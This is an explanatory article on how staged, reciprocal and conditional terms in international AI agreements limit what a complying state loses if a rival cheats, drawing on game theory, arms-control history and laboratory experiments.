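# Staged, reciprocal and conditional AI commitments: limiting what a complying state loses if its rival cheats

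## What can a complying state lose, and which terms limit the loss?

A staged commitment is a promise between states that takes effect in steps. A reciprocal commitment binds each state only as far as the other does the same, and a conditional commitment begins, continues or ends under circumstances the parties agreed in advance. Governments know such terms from arms control, which Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin defined in 1961 as cooperation between potential enemies. Researchers now ask whether the same terms could support limits on artificial intelligence (AI), especially between the United States and China, the two leading countries in AI.

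Suppose two rival states agree to halt some of their most advanced AI work because both fear accidents, misuse or loss of control. One stops, while the other claims to have stopped but continues in secret. The first state finds out months later, then needs more months to decide how to respond and restart its laboratories. By then the complying state, the party that keeps a commitment whatever its rival does, has fallen behind and may not be able to catch up.

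Either country could find itself in that position. When an interviewer asked US Vice President JD Vance whether the United States would pause AI development if the risks became intolerable, he said he did not know, because China might not pause too. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) treats his answer as a case of the "assurance dilemma", in which a deal that would benefit both sides can still fail because neither can tell whether the other will keep its word.

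### Frontier AI, compute and verification

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Developers train and run these systems on compute, meaning chips, data centres and the electricity that powers them. Most proposals for limits start with compute because it is physical. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, points out that states can place checkable controls on chips more easily than on data or algorithms, the other main ingredients of an AI system.

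Verification is any process the parties to an agreement use to assess one another's compliance. A state can do some of it alone, using satellites and intelligence services, which arms control treaties call "national technical means". The rest requires the other side's cooperation. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) combines national technical means, legal protection for whistleblowers, and challenge inspections, in which inspectors visit a suspected site after receiving credible information.

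In arms control, a breakout is a rapid move, secret or open, from compliance to a forbidden capability. Inspectors can use a country's uranium stocks and enrichment plants to estimate how long a nuclear breakout would take, and schedule their visits accordingly. As Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse explain, inspectors cannot make a comparable estimate for AI. Nobody can reliably predict what a given amount of compute will yield, and a computation leaves no physical trace for an inspector to find afterwards.

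### Counting the loss

The amount that a complying state stands to lose is its exposure. A simple formula captures it:

Exposure = *g* × min(*D* + *r*, *T*) + *U*

Here *g* is the rival's relative gain per month of cheating. *D* is the detection delay, the time from the start of the cheating to its discovery, and *r* is the time the complying state then needs to decide and restart. *T* is the time left before the commitment expires. The "min" takes the shorter period, because once the commitment expires the state can resume work even if it hasn't discovered the cheating. *U* is what the state cannot recover even after it has responded.

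The time element comes from *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a pause in frontier AI. Gan uses "exposure" to mean only the time, and multiplying that time by the rival's speed gives a loss.

Suppose a rival gains one month of lead for every month it cheats. If the complying state takes five months to discover the cheating and two to restart its own work, it loses seven months of lead, plus anything irrecoverable. If the commitment instead lapses after three months and work resumes immediately at full speed, the state loses three months. It still loses seven if it renews the commitment on the expiry date, unaware of the cheating, and it loses five if it lets the commitment lapse but needs two months to bring its teams and data centres back up to speed.

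*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes that American models stay about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. On that assumption, the seven months gained by cheating in the example would let China draw level with the United States, or let the United States double its lead.

The rate of one month gained per month of cheating is a guess, and it probably differs between the two sides. A country that is behind learns partly by copying the leader, and when the leader stops, there is less and less left to copy. In Gan's illustrative calibration, a follower six months behind needs twelve months (its catch-up time) to reach a leader that has halted, so it gains an average of half a month per month of cheating. A leader that cheats doesn't slow down in this way, because it was not relying on its rival's discoveries.

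*U* is the hardest part to estimate. A rival might use a temporary lead to gain something lasting, such as a military advantage that remains after the complying state rejoins the race. The complying state may also have revealed secrets while proving its good faith, and no response can make them secret again.

### Terms that shrink the loss

Treaty drafters have standard provisions for managing such risks. Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements* compares them to insurance policies, because they let a state revise or leave an agreement that turns out badly. The provisions that matter most for exposure affect different parts of the formula, and each has a drawback.

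Phased implementation lowers *g* by carrying out a commitment in dated or numbered steps instead of all at once. If the first phase slows the complying state by only a quarter, a rival that continues at full speed gains a quarter of a month per month, and the seven-month loss falls to one and three-quarter months. Drafters can also put irreversible steps last, which postpones *U*. Nelson's *From Risk Reduction to Uncertainty Management* describes limits on an agreement's scope, scale and duration as the standard advice to arms control negotiators. Phasing is similarly cautious but keeps a larger goal.

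Phasing slows the agreement down, so the danger that brought the parties together persists through the early phases. States can also disclose information in phases. Harack and colleagues suggest exempting a few sites from scrutiny at first, or using cryptographic escrow, in which a state commits to a hidden declaration, such as the locations of its sensitive facilities, and reveals the contents piece by piece. They regard designing steps small enough to reassure everyone as an unsolved problem, and do not try to solve it.

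A reciprocity trigger makes one side's duty begin, continue or lapse depending on what the other side does. If a duty begins only once the rival has acted, the complying state risks nothing until then. If the duty lapses when the rival breaches, the trigger shortens *r*, because the government has already settled what it may do and need not argue about it at home or with its partner. A related device, the snapback, quickly restores penalties or restrictions that the parties had lifted.

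Trade law offers an example of a proportionate trigger. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main world trade treaty from 1947 to 1994, a country that raised a barrier in an emergency and offered no compensation could expect its partners to withdraw "substantially equivalent concessions". Helfer notes that governments used this right less and less over the decades, so a trigger on paper does not guarantee a response. Triggers also make an agreement less stable, because a false alarm or a minor lapse can release both sides. They do not shorten the time it takes to detect cheating, and no response can begin until someone notices it.

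A verification-contingent step falls due only after an agreed check has confirmed the previous one. If the parties check every three months, and the check reliably exposes cheating, *D* falls from five months to at most three, and the loss in the example falls from seven to five. The complying state also avoids taking a second, larger step while its rival is still evading the first. These benefits depend heavily on the check's reliability, and a check confined to declared data centres will miss training done elsewhere.

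Checks take time, and they require disclosure that can endanger a state's security. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff. For example, inspectors who visit a military base to count warheads may also learn how to attack it. They write that Saddam Hussein kept obstructing United Nations inspectors in Iraq partly because he feared the visits would expose the apparatus that protected his regime. A refusal to open a site is therefore weak evidence of cheating on its own, and it can stall a staged agreement even when both sides are complying.

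A sunset clause ends a commitment on a set date unless the parties renew it. It caps *T*, and it is the only one of these terms that limits the loss even if nobody discovers or suspects a breach. *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, a study of a random sample of treaties, finds that states use limited durations more when the future is uncertain and when they are more averse to risk. Frontier AI seems to fit that description well. Finke warns that developers who expect the limit to lapse can spend its last months preparing a surge, and that the date gives everyone with a stake an occasion to lobby for or against renewal.

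A withdrawal clause lets a party leave lawfully, usually after a notice period and sometimes only for stated reasons. It helps a government that strongly suspects cheating but cannot prove it, because the government can act before *D* has fully elapsed. If either state leaves a two-state treaty, the agreement ends for both.

Notice periods can instead increase a complying state's loss. Finke recommends four months' notice for an agreement that caps the compute used in training. If the complying state in the example had to wait four months after discovering the cheating, and used that time to prepare its restart, it would lose nine months instead of seven. Notice protects each side against a sudden exit by the other, but it also keeps the complying state bound after its rival cheats, unless the agreement separately allows immediate suspension when one party breaks the rules.

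An escape clause lets a party suspend or loosen a duty in defined circumstances while staying in the agreement. It can shorten *r*, and it means the complying state doesn't have to choose between full restraint and no agreement. But a government may claim an emergency whenever compliance becomes inconvenient. According to Helfer, cooperation breaks down if either kind of clause is too easy to use, but if the clauses are too hard to use, states refuse to sign or break the rules when compliance becomes more burdensome.

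*The Continent of International Law* argues that details such as notice periods and approval requirements keep states from using these clauses opportunistically. Against a cheating rival, though, the value of an approval requirement depends on who gives the approval. If the rival has a say, it can delay the response to its own breach.

### Deterring, detecting and surviving a breach

The terms above serve three aims that discussions of AI agreements often conflate. They can make cheating unattractive, make it visible, or make it survivable for the complying state. An agreement that achieves one of these aims may not achieve the others.

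Verification usually focuses on detecting violations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), for example, concentrates on covert violations and sets enforcement aside. That scope suits a technical study, but a government needs more than detection because, as Gan observes, monitoring can reveal a secret advance and still leave the cheater better off than if it had complied. A 1989 official US assessment of the START nuclear treaty separated three tasks: collecting information, judging how much a violation mattered, and having countermeasures ready in time.

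Deterrence depends on what the rival expects to gain from cheating. In Gan's model, a country scores 2.5 if both sides comply, 3.2 if it cheats and the other side fails to respond in time, and 1.0 if the other side catches it and both resume racing. With those scores, a 32 percent chance of timely discovery makes cheating no better than complying on average, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. But if the rival cheats anyway, because it misjudges the odds or wants to win more than the model assumes, it gets away with it 68 percent of the time. Gan chose the scores as illustrations, not estimates. Other scores would change the percentage, but a deterrent that works by lowering the average payoff from cheating can still leave the complying state badly placed when it fails.

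Survivability is the complying state's ability to absorb the breach. According to Harack and colleagues, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no verification system partly because the great powers thought secret violations were unlikely to seriously threaten their security. Governments may well believe that secret violations of an AI agreement would be a serious threat. For a pause, Gan argues that survivability depends on a response window, the time within which the complying state must discover the cheating to respond effectively.

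Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse would rather prevent breaches than punish them. They think advanced AI could do so much harm that penalties after the fact would be worthless, so they propose chips that block forbidden computations. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) identifies a drawback for the complying state. If a rival has secretly learned to bypass the restrictions, the complying state may need a long time to disable them on its own chips, and the rival's lead grows in the meantime. The paper judges that an agreement that only verifies conduct is likely to be more stable. Either side could abandon such an agreement overnight, but because the complying state could also restart quickly, a rival would gain less by cheating.

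Most of the terms that limit exposure also help to deter cheating, by reducing what the rival can gain from it. They do much less to limit *U*. If a few months of secret work could give a rival an advantage it can use at once and keep, shorter delays and earlier expiry dates help only if they stop the work before the rival gains that advantage.

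## Why can small steps hold where one large pledge would fail?

Phasing limits what a complying state can lose at any one moment. It may also make the rival less likely to cheat, because a state that breaks an early step gives up whatever the later steps would have brought it. Thomas Schelling made this argument in the 1950s with an example in which two people each agree to send a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does the same. Whoever pays second will be tempted to keep the money, and since both can see this, neither wants to pay first. If they split the gifts into many small instalments, each can test the other's good faith without ever risking more than one instalment.

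Economists now call this "starting small". Typical cases are arms reductions and troop withdrawals, which countries rarely settle in one huge agreement, according to a summary on Grantome, a database of research grants.

### Why equal steps unravel

In an invented example, each state gains 3 from its rival's full restraint and loses 2 from its own. If both hold back, each gains 1 overall. If neither does, each gets 0. If only one holds back, it loses 2 and its rival gains 3.

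Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but if both cheat, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. If the two states carry out their restraint all at once, cheating saves a state 2 and leads to no later loss that could outweigh that saving.

The textbook remedy is to have the states face the same choice every year, with each state ending its cooperation for good once the other cheats. A cheater then gains 3 that year and nothing afterwards, while a state that complies gains 1 a year for as long as the arrangement lasts. If there is always at least a two-in-three chance of another year, the arrangement lasts three years or more on average, so a state gains at least as much by complying as by cheating.

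A phased commitment is a little different, because the steps use up a fixed total. Suppose two states divide full restraint into ten equal steps, and each step a state takes loses it 0.2 and gains its rival 0.3. Both states take each step at the same time, then check on each other before the next. Cheating on the first step looks like a bad trade, because the cheater avoids a loss of 0.2 but forfeits a net gain of 0.9 from the other nine steps.

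On the tenth step, though, cheating saves 0.2 and the cheater has nothing left to forfeit. Both states can foresee this, so both expect cheating on that step. Complying on the ninth step then gains nothing either, because the tenth will fail anyway. The same reasoning applies to the eighth step and every one before it, so cooperation fails from the first step.

If both sides know which step is the last and nothing of value comes after it, dividing the commitment into smaller steps does not help, because a thousand equal steps unravel in the same way as ten.

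### Steps that shrink

One way around the problem is a schedule with no last step, in which each step is a fixed fraction *r* of the one before. The first step is 1 − *r* of full restraint, and the steps add up ever closer to full restraint without reaching it.

Take any step of size *s*. Cheating on it saves 2*s*. The steps still to come add up to *s* × *r*/(1 − *r*), and the two states' restraint brings each of them a net gain of 1 per unit (3 minus 2). If later gains count as much as present ones, keeping faith pays when

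*r*/(1 − *r*) ≥ 2, which means *r* ≥ 2/3.

Each step can be at most a third of what remains before it is taken. At *r* = 2/3, the steps are one third of the whole, then two ninths, then four twenty-sevenths. If its rival cheats on the first step, a complying state loses two thirds of a unit, compared with 2 units under a single large pledge. It loses less if the rival cheats on a later step.

A slower schedule is safer still, but the price in time rises steeply.

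| Ratio *r* | First step | Largest loss on one step | Steps to reach half the goal | Steps to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 33% | 0.67 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 20% | 0.40 | 4 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 0.20 | 7 | 22 |
| 0.95 | 5% | 0.10 | 14 | 45 |

If states take one step every three months, the fastest schedule reaches 90 percent of the goal in a year and a half. The schedule with *r* = 0.9 takes five and a half years, which may be too slow for states that fear an accident in the next two years.

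The slower schedule also makes the agreement safer in a second way. At *r* = 2/3, a state is exactly indifferent between cheating and complying, so a small misjudgement of what the rival would save by cheating is enough to break the agreement. At *r* = 0.9, the future gains from complying are four and a half times what cheating would save, so the agreement can hold even if the rival is more tempted to cheat than expected.

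Rivals with less to gain from a deal need a slower schedule, because *r* must be at least the cost of a state's own restraint divided by the value of the rival's. If the rival's restraint were worth only 2.2 instead of 3, with the cost still at 2, *r* would have to be at least 0.91. The two states could still make a deal, but even the fastest workable schedule would need 25 steps to reach 90 percent.

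A longer schedule also gives the deal more time to collapse for unrelated reasons, such as a change of government. Suppose the chance of this is 10 percent between steps. Future gains are then less certain, and the schedule with *r* = 2/3 no longer holds. The fastest schedule that still holds has *r* of about 0.74 and needs eight steps to reach 90 percent of the goal. The deal has about a 43 percent chance of surviving eight steps and about a 10 percent chance of surviving 22. If the risk depends on elapsed time instead of the number of steps, the parties can reduce it by taking the steps closer together, but only as fast as they can check them.

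All of this assumes that a state notices cheating before it takes its next step. If it notices one step late, its largest loss on the fastest schedule rises from 0.67 to 1.11, so the cost and speed of monitoring limit how finely states can usefully divide a commitment.

### Giving the last step a reason

No real treaty has infinitely many steps. At some point the steps become too small to measure, so the last measurable step is in effect the final one. Negotiators therefore need to give states a reason to carry it out.

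The economists Leslie Marx and Steven Matthews studied people who contribute bit by bit to a shared project. They showed in 2000 that several rounds of contributions can fund a project that a single round cannot, provided that finishing it brings a jump in value. A bridge that is nine tenths built, for example, is worth very little.

The same idea can make the ten equal steps hold. Suppose each state receives a bonus once both have finished, perhaps because some danger disappears only when the last forbidden project stops. A bonus of 0.2 is enough to make the tenth step worth keeping, because cheating on it saves only 0.2. Cheating on the ninth step would forfeit both the bonus and the tenth step's gain, so the incentive to comply is stronger there, and it grows with each earlier step. A single large pledge would need a bonus of 2, ten times as large, to have the same effect.

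Arms or AI agreements may not offer such a bonus, because many forms of restraint bring benefits roughly in proportion to how far they go. Negotiators can create one, for instance by lifting sanctions only at the end, but then the parties have to trust someone to deliver it.

### Is the threat to stop believable?

In the example, a state that catches its rival cheating stops cooperating for good, which is the harshest response available within the agreement. But both states would usually gain by starting again after a breach, and a rival that expects forgiveness has less to fear from cheating.

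Schelling thought small steps also make threats more credible. In his example, a government that gives foreign aid threatens to end the whole programme over some misuse of funds. The recipient may ignore the threat because carrying it out would hurt both sides so much. A threat to make a small cut for each small misuse is easier to believe, and if the recipient doubts it at first, a few cuts may persuade it without much damage. A complying state can likewise hold back its next step more readily than it can abandon a treaty.

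But a rival can also cheat in small steps. If the only available response is to end the agreement, the rival can break it a little at a time, with no single breach that seems to justify ending it. Schelling himself pointed this out. Responses need to be proportionate to the likely breaches. This is harder than dividing the duties, because governments have to agree in advance on what counts as a small breach and what the penalty should be.

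### Small steps as a test of intentions

So far each state has known what the other wants, but in practice states usually don't. A government may think its rival would willingly match its restraint, or may suspect that the rival wants it to hold back only so that the rival can get ahead.

In the example, an honest rival keeps its word as long as the other side does. It may do so to protect its reputation, or because it sincerely prefers that both sides hold back. A dishonest rival cheats whenever that serves it best. The complying state is honest, so it only has to choose whether to take part.

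A state that makes a full pledge gains 1 if its rival is honest and loses 2 if its rival cheats. If the rival is honest with probability *p*, the pledge is worth making when *p* − 2(1 − *p*) is at least zero, so *p* must be at least 2/3. Few governments would trust a strategic rival that much.

Now suppose the states begin with one tenth of the restraint and carry out the rest only if both keep that first step. An honest rival still brings a gain of 1 in the end, but if the rival cheats on the first step, the complying state loses only 0.2. The condition becomes *p* − 0.2(1 − *p*) ≥ 0, which holds when *p* is at least 1/6. A government can therefore have reason to take the first step even if it thinks its rival is probably lying.

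Schelling thought that small bargains of this kind also let each side show that it understands the value of trust and knows the other does too. He suggested that states facing a major negotiation might look for minor matters to settle first, for practice. He also noticed that a state may be reluctant to propose a deal because doing so makes it look eager. A history of successful small bargains removes some of that embarrassment.

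Starting small can make sense even when nobody is hiding anything. Hua and Watson (2022), in *Starting small in project choice*, cite earlier research showing that partners sometimes do best to start small simply because they don't yet know whether the partnership will work. An untried inspection system would create this kind of uncertainty.

### The patient cheater

The figure of 1/6 is too optimistic because it assumes that a dishonest rival will reveal itself on the first, low-stakes step, which a clever rival has no reason to do.

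If the rival breaks the first step, it gains 0.3 and the agreement ends. If it honours that step, it gains a net 0.1, then gains another 2.7 by cheating when the complying state carries out the remaining nine tenths. Waiting to cheat therefore gives the rival a total gain of 2.8 instead of 0.3. The complying state loses 1.7 overall, nearly as much as if it had made the full pledge at the start.

Once a government allows for this, the probability of honesty it needs rises back from 1/6 to about 63 percent, close to the 67 percent needed for the single full pledge. The small first step has therefore helped almost not at all, and it may even have done harm if the government took the rival's good behaviour as proof of good intentions.

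Hua and Watson describe the same difficulty with a manager and a new employee. The manager can assign unimportant tasks at first, hoping that a bad worker will shirk while little is at stake. But if the manager plans to raise the stakes quickly, a bad worker does better to behave well until the important tasks arrive, and the manager learns less from the trial period.

### Making the first step expensive to fake

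One reply is to make the first step so large that a cheater gains nothing by complying with it and cheating later. In the two-step version of the example, the first step would have to be at least three fifths of the whole. At three fifths, a cheater gains 1.8 whether it breaks the first step or waits for the second. The complying state then risks 1.2 on the first step and needs to believe there is about a 55 percent chance that its rival is honest. That is an improvement on 67 percent but still far above 1/6.

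The best-known version of this reply is Andrew Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000). He argues that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. He applies the idea to Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's attempts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War.

Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, present a two-round version of Kydd's model. Each state is either benign or hostile, and neither knows which the other is. A benign state gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from exploiting the other, so it prefers to cooperate if the other does. A hostile state gets 1 from mutual cooperation and 2 from exploiting the other. Either kind loses 1 if the other exploits it and gets 0 if neither cooperates. The first round's payoffs are the second round's multiplied by a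 factor that sets how much the first round matters.

If the first round matters too little, hostile states cooperate in it, at least some of the time, to set up a bigger betrayal in the second. If it matters too much, benign states don't dare to cooperate. Only benign states cooperate when the first round's importance falls between these extremes, so cooperation proves good intentions. Kydd claims that this middle range exists however little the states trust each other at the start.

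A hostile state is also unsure whom it is facing. When trust is low, it expects that the other side is probably hostile too, which would leave it nobody to betray in the second round. It is then unlikely to gain anything by pretending to be benign, so even a fairly small loss in the first round is enough to deter it from pretending.

However, the claim is weaker than it sounds. With the payoffs above, if each state thinks there is a 25 percent chance that the other is benign, the stakes of the first round must be between 50 and 100 percent of those of the second. If the chance is 10 percent, the range narrows to between 20 and 25 percent, and at 5 percent it is only 10 to about 11 percent. The range never disappears entirely, but to set the first round's stakes within it, governments would need to know a great deal about a hostile rival's calculations, which the rival is unlikely to reveal.

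High trust also causes a problem, because benign states that already trust each other will go on to the second round whatever they learn from the first. This gives a hostile state a strong reason to cooperate until then.

Offensive realists, who hold that states must assume the worst about each other, think the right first step will almost never be available in practice. They argue that a hostile state can risk any gesture that a frightened state can. Yoder and Haynes reply that Kydd's logic is sound if states are rational, but that it is unclear whether leaders believe the signals they receive. In their laboratory test, cooperation was less common than the model predicts.

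### Making honesty worth more than any one betrayal

The other way to deal with a patient cheater is to make cheating unprofitable at every step. The shrinking steps already do this for a rival with the payoffs in the example. At *r* = 0.9, the rival always gains more by complying than it would save by cheating, so it complies to the end even if it is dishonest.

Small steps can fail when cheating wins a prize whose size does not depend on the size of the step. Suppose that cheating at any step would also give the rival a lasting advantage worth 0.1. The gains still to come shrink towards zero as the schedule proceeds, and from the twentieth step onwards they are too small to outweigh that prize. A complying state that foresees this has a reason to stop earlier, and the unravelling begins again. With a larger prize, the problem starts at an earlier step. Making the steps smaller does not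 help, because the prize stays the same.

A benefit that never runs out would help, such as trade or the safety that each further year of the rival's restraint provides. Hua and Watson model benefits of this kind. In each period, one party sets the stakes by choosing how much to entrust to the other. The other either cooperates, which benefits both in proportion to the stakes, or betrays, which brings it a larger one-time gain and ends the relationship. They label the second party only by its payoffs, as "good" if endless cooperation at full stakes is worth more to it than a single betrayal, and "bad" if it is worth less.

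A worked example of their set-up shows how slow the process can be. Suppose the parties value each period's gains 10 percent less than the previous period's. Cooperating forever at full stakes is then worth ten periods' gains. A party that could get eight periods' gains from a betrayal will keep cooperating, while one that could get twelve will eventually betray. The second party will betray immediately rather than wait only if the stakes rise by no more than about 1.9 percent per period. At that rate, going from a tenth of full stakes to the full amount takes 126 periods.

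A rival that gains more from betrayal is easier to expose. If a betrayal were worth 20, the stakes could rise by 5.6 percent per period, and the same climb would take 43 periods. An almost trustworthy rival is the hardest to expose because it loses so little by waiting to betray.

Hua and Watson find that, in theory, cooperation can begin whatever mix of good and bad types a party might face, as long as the relationship starts small enough and grows gradually. Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment* reaches a similar conclusion for partners who doubt each other, however pessimistic they are at first.

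A slow schedule is hard to keep, though, because after a rival has passed a few early tests, both sides may want to skip ahead to the larger gains. A dishonest rival that expects this will pass the tests to bring it about. Fixing the pace in the treaty may help if the parties make it hard to change.

The stakes in these models grow, while the steps in the earlier schedule shrink, because the schedule divides a fixed total of restraint, which must run out. Hua and Watson's parties instead choose how much to entrust to each other in every period, and that amount can stay high for ever. A schedule for a fixed total can still start with small, growing steps, such as 5, 10 and 20 percent, before tapering off, because none of those steps is larger than a third of what remains.

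Long-lasting benefits can also make an agreement harder to reach. *Bargaining Enforcement and International Cooperation* models a negotiation in which states first bargain over the terms and then face a repeated prisoner's dilemma in keeping them. The more the states care about the future, the easier the deal is to enforce, but each also has more reason to hold out for better terms because it will have to live with them for longer. Two rivals could both be confident that a staged agreement would hold and still spend years arguing over the size of the first step.

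## Do rivals answer small concessions in kind?

The schedules in the previous section assume that two states have already agreed on a plan. Rivals that deeply distrust each other may never agree on one, and then nothing happens unless one of them moves first without a promise in return. The American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way to do this in his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*. He called it graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. He saw the arms race as a spiral in which each side's threats provoke new threats from the other, and he thought conciliatory acts could reverse it.

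### Osgood's rules

A government that follows GRIT first publicly announces a small concession and its date, so that everyone can see whether it keeps its word. It then makes the concession on time, even if the rival has promised nothing, because waiting for a promise would mean negotiating over the concession again.

In its announcement, the first state invites a reply but does not demand a particular one. The rival can choose a concession that suits it, perhaps in a different field, so two states with very different forces don't first have to work out what counts as an equal exchange. Osgood also wanted the steps to vary in kind and to be easy for the rival to check.

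The government keeps its capacity to retaliate throughout, which in Osgood's day meant enough nuclear weapons to answer an attack. If the rival exploits a concession, the government does just enough to cancel the gain, then resumes its programme of concessions. If the rival answers in kind, the government makes a larger concession next. Peace Magazine's *Escalation or Reconciliation* outlines the same sequence as an alternative to military escalation in Ukraine.

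A state can lose more under GRIT than under an agreed schedule. Osgood advised governments to keep taking steps for a while even if the rival doesn't respond, because a suspicious rival will probably dismiss the first step as a trick. In the previous section's example, a state loses 2 by fully restraining itself. It would lose 0.6 by taking three unanswered steps of a tenth each, but only 0.2 under an agreed schedule if it stopped as soon as its rival broke the first step. However, a state using GRIT has signed nothing, so it can stop whenever it likes.

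It is harder to decide how large each step should be. The Belfer Center's *Bold initiatives reduce tensions 50 years ago and today* explains that Osgood wanted each step to be small and reversible enough to keep the United States safe, yet large enough to convince the adversary that something had really changed. These aims conflict because a rival has little reason to be impressed by a concession that its opponent can quickly undo. In *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, written for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Bidgood and Revill (2026) examine three American and Soviet initiatives and advise states that want a reply to choose steps that require a sacrifice and are hard to reverse. Such steps may well make a reply more likely, but they also increase what the complying state loses if none comes.

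### Experiments with students

In 1968 the psychologists Marc Pilisuk and Paul Skolnick tested Osgood's idea in a simulated arms race in which students decided how many of their missiles to turn into factories. Some students unknowingly faced a programmed opponent that either copied their last move or disarmed slightly further than they had. Students cooperated more with both kinds of programme than with real opponents. Svenn Lindskold reviewed the laboratory research in 1978 and found broad support for Osgood's rules, including the advice to announce a step and then carry it out.

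Experiments with programmed opponents show how people respond to someone who reliably behaves well, but not how often two suspicious players cooperate when each is free to cheat.

Andreoni and Samuelson (2006), in *Building rational cooperation*, put real players on both sides. They had 110 undergraduates at the University of Wisconsin play 1,100 games of two rounds each, and no student met the same partner twice. In each round a player could take a sum of points or give the partner three times as many. Giving was the cooperative choice, but taking always earned the player more in that round. The sums a player could take in the two rounds added up to ten points, and the split varied at random.

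| Share of stakes in round two | Players cooperating in round one | Players cooperating in round two | Average points per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13% | no stakes | 25.4 |
| 30% | 16% | 22% | 27.1 |
| 50% | 42% | 14% | 31.2 |
| 60% | 55% | 16% | 32.7 |
| 70% | 67% | 13% | 31.6 |
| 90% | 78% | 8% | 26.0 |
| 100% | no stakes | 10% | 24.2 |

Two players would earn 60 points between them if both always gave, but only 20 if both always took. Pairs did best when the stakes were somewhat higher in the second round than in the first. Andreoni and Samuelson fitted a curve to all the games and conclude that the second round's stakes should be one and a half to two times the first's.

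The result supports starting small, but the benefit is modest. Pairs earned about six points more with equal stakes in the two rounds than with everything in one round, and moving from equal stakes to the best split added only 1.5 points per pair. Most of the improvement therefore came from having something at stake in both rounds. Even at the best split, pairs earned only about 13 points above the minimum of 20, compared with the 40 that full cooperation would have added.

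The 90 percent row resembles the case of the patient cheater in the previous section, who behaves well on the first tenth of an agreement in order to exploit the rest. In that row, 78 percent of players cooperated when a tenth of the stakes was at risk, and 8 percent cooperated when the other nine tenths were. Across all the games in which both rounds had stakes, both players cooperated in the first round 232 times. In the second round of those games, both cooperated again in only 26, both defected in 127, and one defected while the other cooperated in 79.

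Players also became less trusting with experience, cooperating in 34 percent of their choices overall but only 26 percent in the last ten of each student's twenty games. The results are more hopeful for negotiators when players set the stakes themselves. They tend to move towards starting small, and they gain more from it than players who have the same split imposed on them.

Kurzban, Rigdon and Wilson (2008), in *Incremental Approaches to Establishing Trust*, tested whether growing steps work better than other patterns. One player could invest money in another, with no guarantee of a fair return. Investments could only grow in one version, could only shrink in a second, could be any amount each time in a third, and were limited to a single investment in a fourth. The results were mixed. Repeated investments generally produced more cooperation than a single one, and players who could choose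 the amounts seemed to prefer building trust gradually, but these results do not establish that growing steps work best.

Gradualism did better in an experiment that Maoliang Ye and co-authors published in 2020. Group members gained only if everyone contributed. Groups whose required contribution rose gradually reached the highest level more often than groups that started there or jumped to it after a few easy rounds. In this game, nobody gains by holding back once everyone else contributes, so members only need confidence in one another. A state in an arms agreement may also have to resist the temptation to cheat.

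None of these percentages reliably predicts how governments would behave. The Wisconsin students earned about 7 to 24 dollars, and they learned of a betrayal as soon as the round ended. A state might discover that it had been cheated only months later and be unable to recover what it had lost. Andreoni and Samuelson also found that students cooperated more readily when less was at stake, which suggests that governments guarding their security would be warier. But a state has more to lose by betraying a partner, because it deals with the same rival for decades, whereas the students never met the same partner again. The experiments could therefore also overstate how hard it is for states to cooperate.

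### Kennedy's test suspension, 1963

On 10 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, President John F. Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni later called what followed "the Kennedy experiment" and treated it as a real-world trial of ideas like Osgood's.

The Soviet Union replied quickly. Its press printed Kennedy's speech in full, and its diplomats dropped their objections to sending United Nations observers to Yemen. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said his country would stop producing strategic bombers, although missiles were already replacing them. By the end of June the two governments had agreed to set up a direct communications link, the "hotline". In August they and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned all nuclear tests except those underground.

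Kennedy risked very little. Neither superpower had tested in the atmosphere since 1962, the United States could go on testing underground, and its pledge lapsed if anyone else broke the pause. Atmospheric explosions scatter radioactive debris that aircraft can collect far from the test site, so even without inspectors, the United States could have detected Soviet cheating quickly and resumed testing before losing much.

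The timing makes it hard to establish the Belfer Center account's claim that Kennedy's test halt worked and led directly to the treaty. In the speech announcing the halt, Kennedy also announced that Khrushchev had already agreed to high-level test-ban talks in Moscow, so at least some Soviet cooperation came before the concession. The two countries had been negotiating about tests since 1958. The missile crisis had frightened both governments, and Khrushchev's worsening quarrel with China gave him another reason to improve relations with Washington.

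The speech may still have made it easier for Khrushchev to settle. But the exchange of concessions did not grow as Osgood had hoped. Both countries kept testing underground and building missiles for years afterwards.

### The Soviet test halt of 1985–87

Mikhail Gorbachev took a larger risk and got less in return. In July 1985 he announced that the Soviet Union would stop all nuclear tests from 6 August until the end of the year, and for longer if the United States stopped too. He renewed the halt several times and kept it until the Americans tested in February 1987. According to Bidgood and Revill, the United States carried out more than 20 tests during the halt.

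The Soviet Union therefore gave up a year and a half of testing while the United States carried on. It could respond quickly once it decided to, and it resumed testing within weeks of the American test in February, but it could not recover the lost time. The United States was testing openly and had never promised to stop, so the Soviet loss came from continuing to wait for a reply.

Washington instead invited Soviet experts to measure an American test in Nevada, which would help verify limits on the size of explosions but would not stop testing. The two governments had no agreed way to check the Soviet halt, so the United States relied on its own intelligence and distant seismic stations. In 1986 a private American group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, arranged with Soviet scientists to place seismometers near the main Soviet test site, but this was not an intergovernmental inspection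 system.

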